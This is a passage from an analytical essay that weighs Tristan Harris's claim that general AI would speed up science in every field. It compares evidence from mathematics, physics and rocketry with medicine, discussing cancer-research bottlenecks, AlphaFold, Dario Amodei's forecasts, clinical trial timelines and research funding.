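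Their explanation is that AI draws people toward subjects that already have plenty of data. Successful scientists may also be quicker to adopt new tools, so AI may not have caused the threefold difference. Most of the papers used older kinds of machine learning, which need a lot of data on one subject. A general model trained on the whole literature might spread research across more subjects again. For now, though, the study is a reason not to assume that a tool useful in every field will advance every part of each field, since scientists can be far more productive with AI while neglected questions in their field stay neglected.

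### Rocketry

The evidence is weakest for Harris's own example, rocketry. No independent study seems to have measured whether AI shortens the time it takes to develop a rocket, so the evidence is mostly statements from companies.

The Dubai engineering company LEAP 71 announced in June 2024 that it had successfully fired a small 3D-printed rocket engine designed by its software, Noyron. The company said it had gone from final specification to manufacturing in under two weeks. One engine can't show how much time the software saved over an ordinary team. Noyron also works from physics and engineering rules that people wrote into it, so it is quite different from the general intelligence Harris has in mind.

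The physics results give some indirect evidence. One of the 50 problems in *TheoPhysEval* was to simulate fluid flowing over a flat plate, a basic exercise in aerodynamics, and GPT-6 Astra solved it. An agent that can do this could probably save a rocket engineer some time on calculations.

In September 2026 OpenAI's AI also solved the most famous mathematical problem about fluids. It proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in a finite time even when the flow starts out smooth. Engineers use approximate solutions to these equations to simulate the flow through an engine or around a rocket, and they had designed working rockets for decades before the proof. They also have to build each engine and fire it on a test stand, often many times, before anyone will trust it with a satellite or a crew.

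### Comparing the fields

| Field | How people check a result | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and theoretical computer science | Software or specialists check the proof | Counts of solved problems |
| Cryptography | Multiply the factors together | Two records in one month |
| Theoretical physics | Compare with a specialist's answer | Mainly one test of 50 calculations |
| AI research | Run the new model on standard tests | One assessment of one company |
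| Software | Test the program, then see whether people use it | Counts of releases and downloads |
| Rocketry | Fire the engine and fly the rocket | Company statements |

Gains look largest where a computer can check the answer. One reason is that developers can train a model on such problems by letting it try repeatedly and automatically rewarding the right answers, which they can't do with rocket launches. Kapoor and colleagues expected this kind of gap when they separated checkable tasks from open-ended ones.

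But part of the pattern may come from how AI's effects are measured. Researchers write tests with definite answers because those are easy to grade, so AI's successes are most visible in fields where they are easy to count. Chandra and colleagues had trouble finding suitable problems in some areas of physics for this reason. AI could be helping a good deal in geology or engineering without anyone having measured it. The evidence for physical fields is too sparse to show whether the effect is small or just unmeasured, and the figures for AI research and scientists' working hours each depend mainly on a single study.

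The results quite strongly support one part of Harris's claim, that intelligence can contribute to several fields in a way that rocket engines have not. Anthropic's Claude models contributed to the Riemann hypothesis, the 3-SAT result and the larger factoring record, and one of them solved 46 of the 50 physics problems. But these four fields are closely related and all rely heavily on mathematics, while Harris chose rocketry and biology because they are so far apart.

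## The test case of medicine: would more intelligence cure cancer?

Harris has questioned how much medicine would gain from more intelligence. On 30 April 2026, four weeks after he went on Modern Wisdom and predicted an explosion of new science, his own podcast released an episode about cancer with Emilia Javorsky, a physician who directs the Futures Program at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI. She argued that a lack of intelligence is not what holds back a cure. Harris agreed, saying they had established that "intelligence isn't the bottleneck," according to the Center for Humane Technology's transcript.

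Javorsky (2026) had made the same case at greater length that March in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*. She disputes the promise that superintelligence will cure cancer, but she expects more specialized AI to help a good deal.

### More knowledge, few cures

Javorsky argues that medicine has already had an explosion of knowledge. In the 1950s, she writes, medical knowledge was doubling every 50 years, and by 2020 it was doubling every 73 days by some estimates. Yet cancer deaths and the number of new drugs approved each year have stayed largely flat.

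The 73-day figure can't be right in any ordinary sense. Doubling every 73 days means five doublings a year, so knowledge would grow 32-fold in one year and about a thousandfold in two. The Center for Humane Technology later noted that the figure comes from a 2011 paper with no stated method. The figure was for 2020, so in 2011 it could only have been a guess.

Cancer death rates have also fallen. Amodei puts the fall at about 2 percent a year over the last few decades. The American Cancer Society's figures for the United States show a drop of 34 percent between 1991 and 2022, which is closer to 1.3 percent a year. Some of that drop comes from people smoking less rather than from better treatment. But Javorsky is right about esophageal cancer, which killed her father. Five-year survival was about 20 percent when he fell ill in 2011, and she found that it had risen only to 21.9 percent. The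 US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 50 new drugs in 2024, about twice its usual annual number in the 2000s.

Still, research has grown much faster than its results. But publishing more papers is different from having more intelligence. No oncologist can read everything published on cancer, and an AI that could might notice a treatment that specialists had overlooked. Javorsky argues more convincingly that there are already more trained scientists than laboratory benches and grants to support them. A million AI scientists in a data center would face the same shortage, unless their ideas were good enough to need fewer experiments.

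### What AlphaFold needed

During the episode, Harris asked Javorsky whether she was denying that AI could massively accelerate physics or math. She was not, but she said that while physicists and mathematicians have known rules to reason from, biologists have no such rules to give an AI. She added that even if you covered the Earth in computer chips, you could not simulate one person's biology for a minute.

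That matters less because curing a disease doesn't require simulating a whole person. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, the best-known success of AI in biology, makes useful predictions without such a simulation. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated shape, and the shape determines what can attach to it, including a drug. Working out a handful of these shapes in the laboratory could take a doctoral student years. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids, and in July 2021 DeepMind released predictions for nearly every protein in the human body.

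The program learned to do this mainly from examples. Since 1971 biologists had been adding the structures they worked out to the Protein Data Bank, which now holds about 240,000, according to the University of Sussex's *The right questions for AI in biological research*. AlphaFold therefore weakens Javorsky's argument about simulation but supports her argument about data. Its designers also had a clearly defined answer to aim for and a way to check the program's predictions against new experiments.

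The predictions have helped drug designers. A scientist writing for Cancer Research UK (2026) reported that, by his laboratory's analysis, they had doubled the number of proteins a drug could plausibly target. But the news site Transformer pointed out in August 2026 that even perfect knowledge of every protein's shape would not explain why a tumor spreads.

Cancer has no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank. Cancer includes more than 200 diseases, and cells within a single tumor carry different mutations. Researchers usually have to kill a cell to measure what is in it, so they can't watch the same cell change. Trey Ideker, who studies cancer with computers, told Fortune (2025) that capturing and linking patient data deserves as much investment as computing power. For the same reason, Javorsky wants a national collection of cancer data modeled on UK Biobank, which has followed half a million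 people for about 20 years.

### Amodei's forecast

Amodei, who has worked in biology and knows these problems well, still predicted in 2024 that powerful AI would deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He has in mind a "virtual biologist" that would choose experiments, direct the people or robots carrying them out, and invent better ways to measure cells. Such an AI could work on the shortage of data. He thinks skeptics wrongly imagine AI as a tool for analyzing the data people already have.

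Amodei bases the forecast on a small class of discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, better microscopes, and mRNA vaccines. He estimates that biologists make about one of these a year and that together they drive more than half of all progress in the field. He believes more talent could increase that rate tenfold. He argues that the same few people tend to make these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck, and that many could have come earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general editing tool. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.

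These are reasonable arguments, but they rest on hindsight. CRISPR looks like an obvious opportunity now because it worked, and nobody lists the equally promising ideas that took years and failed. Scientists who make several great discoveries may also have better laboratories and more money than their colleagues.

However, the estimate is less extravagant than it sounds. If these discoveries account for half of progress and come ten times as fast, while the other half continues at today's pace, biology as a whole would move 5.5 times as fast. Ten years would then bring 55 years of progress, which is just inside Amodei's range.

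In *F Cancer*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, takes a position between the two. He agrees with Javorsky that the right algorithm would not magically solve cancer and that some useful drugs fail for commercial reasons. But he thinks she underrates how much the algorithm matters and how far today's AI is from reasoning well about chemistry and biology. He sees a lack of the right kind of intelligence as one bottleneck among several. This is easier to defend than Harris's statement that intelligence isn't the bottleneck, because cancer researchers don't understand the disease well enough, and some of what they are missing may be ideas.

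### From mice to patients

Javorsky told Harris, "It is probably the best time in human history to be a mouse." Researchers can cure cancer in mice, but she said more than 90 percent of the treatments that work in mice fail in people. In her summary of her essay, she gives the failure rate as 97 percent. The number depends on which drugs and which kinds of failure you count.

A failure rate this high can also be an argument for AI. If 3 drugs in 100 succeed and better prediction raised that to 9, the same number of trials would produce three times as many working drugs. That prediction would require good human data, which Javorsky says is missing.

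Each drug would still need testing. Javorsky said that most cancer trials have to follow patients for five or six years. She contrasted them with the COVID vaccine trials, which had plenty of volunteers, a disease that appeared within 7 to 10 days, and a decade of earlier work on mRNA. AI also can't create more patients to enroll, so a large number of new drug candidates would compete for the same people.

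Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Suppose half the patients with some advanced cancer die within a year. To have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting that a drug cuts this to 45 percent, researchers would need about 3,100 patients, half of them on the existing treatment. If the drug cut deaths to 10 percent, they would need only about 40 patients for the same chance. A much better drug would thus largely solve the shortage of patients, but researchers would still have to wait most of a year to see who survived. If the drug were meant to stop a cancer from returning after surgery, they might have to wait five years.

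Researchers could shorten the wait for trial results with a surrogate endpoint, an early sign, such as a substance in the blood, that reliably predicts how long patients will live. Javorsky calls finding these "the highest-leverage technical problem in medicine" and says they could cut trials from a decade to a few years. This seems to conflict with her statement in the same summary that AI "cannot compress time." AI might help find the signs, but researchers can confirm them only with results from patients they have already followed for years. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* makes a similar point about diseases that develop over decades.

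In a June 2026 essay, Amodei also suggested that democracies coordinate their approval systems so that drugs developed with AI get faster and better testing. Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about drug development, objects that a more promising drug does not take less time to prove. She would rather have more small, early trials in people.

The trial record so far is thin. By August 2026, no drug labeled as AI-discovered had reached the market, according to Transformer. Two mid-stage trials, neither for cancer, have had mixed results. Insilico Medicine used AI to find and design rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, and published results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025 from 71 patients treated for 12 weeks. Among the 18 on the highest dose, the volume of air they could breathe out rose by an average of 98 milliliters, while it fell by 20 in the placebo group. That is encouraging,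 but the trial was too small and short to show whether the drug extends lives. In May 2025, Recursion dropped REC-994, which it had identified using AI as a treatment for a rare disorder of blood vessels in the brain. Early scans from a trial of 62 people had looked hopeful, but longer follow-up did not confirm those results.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* that Amodei conceded in August 2026 that the promise to cure cancer had become a cliché and that most people found it deceptive. Three months later, according to Constantin (2026) in *Can AI cure cancer?*, he told investors in Anthropic's share offering that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. His 2024 essay was more careful. It counted the years only from the arrival of powerful AI, and he expected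 some rare cancers to persist.

Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, called the new timeline impossible. *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026) collects similar replies from people who like AI. The cardiologist Eric Topol, who is very optimistic about AI in health, also called it impossible. Dave Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, expects steady and incremental progress. Nicolas Kirchuk, the head of a cancer drug company, noted that a drug entering trials now would reach patients in the 2030s. He thought it more realistic to turn advanced cancer into a disease people live with, like HIV.

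### Money and incentives

Javorsky's last argument is that useful drugs can fail because nobody profits from them. Doctors hold new antibiotics in reserve to keep bacteria from becoming resistant, so sales stay low. Her example is halicin, which researchers found with AI and announced in 2020. Patients still can't get it, and she says the science did not fail. But the 2020 results came from laboratory dishes and mice, so by her own reasoning there is a good chance that halicin would not work in people.

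Antibiotics are also a poor guide to cancer drugs, which often sell for very high prices. Cures can be very profitable too. The drugs that cure hepatitis C earned their maker tens of billions of dollars. A better example, which Marcus takes from her essay, is the cancer drug tanespimycin. It was difficult to make and its patent had little time left, so further investment was hard to justify. More intelligence might have led to a cheaper way to make it but could not have extended the patent.

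Javorsky also compares the $540 billion that she says private companies were expected to spend on building superintelligence in 2026 with the National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion, which she correctly calculates is 1.3 percent as much. The comparison is lopsided because spending on that scale pays for data centers that also run today's chatbots and coding tools, while the institute is only one of many funders of cancer research, along with drug companies and charities.

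Harris went further and said that AI was "robbing billions of dollars" from cancer research. Congress sets the institute's budget, and it would not receive the money if investors spent less on data centers. The claim is more plausible for biotechnology start-ups, which seek money from some of the same investors as AI companies. Javorsky said that venture funding for biotechnology was at a ten-year low, but higher interest rates have also hurt biotechnology companies.

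Harris proposed redirecting a third of the AI money to better uses, including data collection and specialized medical AI. That would be $180 billion, or 25 times the institute's budget. Some of it could pay for the missing data. But if cancer research is short of patients and time, those shortages will limit the benefit of more money as well as more intelligence.

### Can Harris hold both positions?

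The discussion in the episode is consistent with a weaker claim, that AI can help medicine. Javorsky called herself "super bullish" on AI in medicine, and she and Harris discussed AI that reads mammograms, predicts whether a compound will be toxic, and helps surgeons see whether they have removed a whole tumor. But developers build most of these tools for one job. A better mammogram reader doesn't advance rocketry, so in Harris's comparison it counts as an ordinary technology. His claim is about general intelligence, and the medical evidence for that is more mundane. Anthropic's founders say their AI can cut the time it takes to write a clinical trial report from months to minutes, and Marcus expects AI to help with paperwork and with recruiting patients.

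The strong form does not fit what Harris accepted. He had told Bartlett to expect an explosion of scientific development "everywhere," which includes medicine. He had also told Hagens that AI could bring a hundred years of scientific progress in one. Amodei wrote that he was "very skeptical" of that pace in biology. Harris's figure was five to ten times faster than the forecast he and Javorsky criticized.

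Harris may have been describing what AI companies believe when he used the strong form of the claim, as he often does. But in the TED talk and the Bartlett interview, he argued for it as his own view. There is also no clear sign that he changed his mind, since the two statements came out within a month of each other.

A more charitable reading is that Harris cares mainly about power, and that power depends on fields with fewer bottlenecks than medicine. A company could become dominant in hacking, stock trading and military planning while cancer remained uncured. This claim is coherent but narrower, and biology would be a bad example of what general intelligence advances.

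Engineered pathogens, one of Harris's main fears, raise another difficulty. If biology is too complicated for AI to cure cancer, he needs to explain why AI would be so useful to someone designing a disease. A partial answer is that an attacker can start from an existing pathogen and doesn't have to prove to a regulator that it is safe. But that answer depends on the particular demands of each task, which the strong form of his claim leaves out.

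Harris uses the strong form of his claim when he describes AI's power and doubts it when companies promise cures. This makes AI's dangers look large and its benefits small. He doesn't need to do this to argue for caution, because his warning on Making Sense about pathogens already allowed for new cancer drugs. Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley, also accepts that delay could do harm. She carries a mutation that gives her about a one in four chance of breast cancer, and she wrote that she would wait a little longer for a cure if it let people approach AI more carefully.
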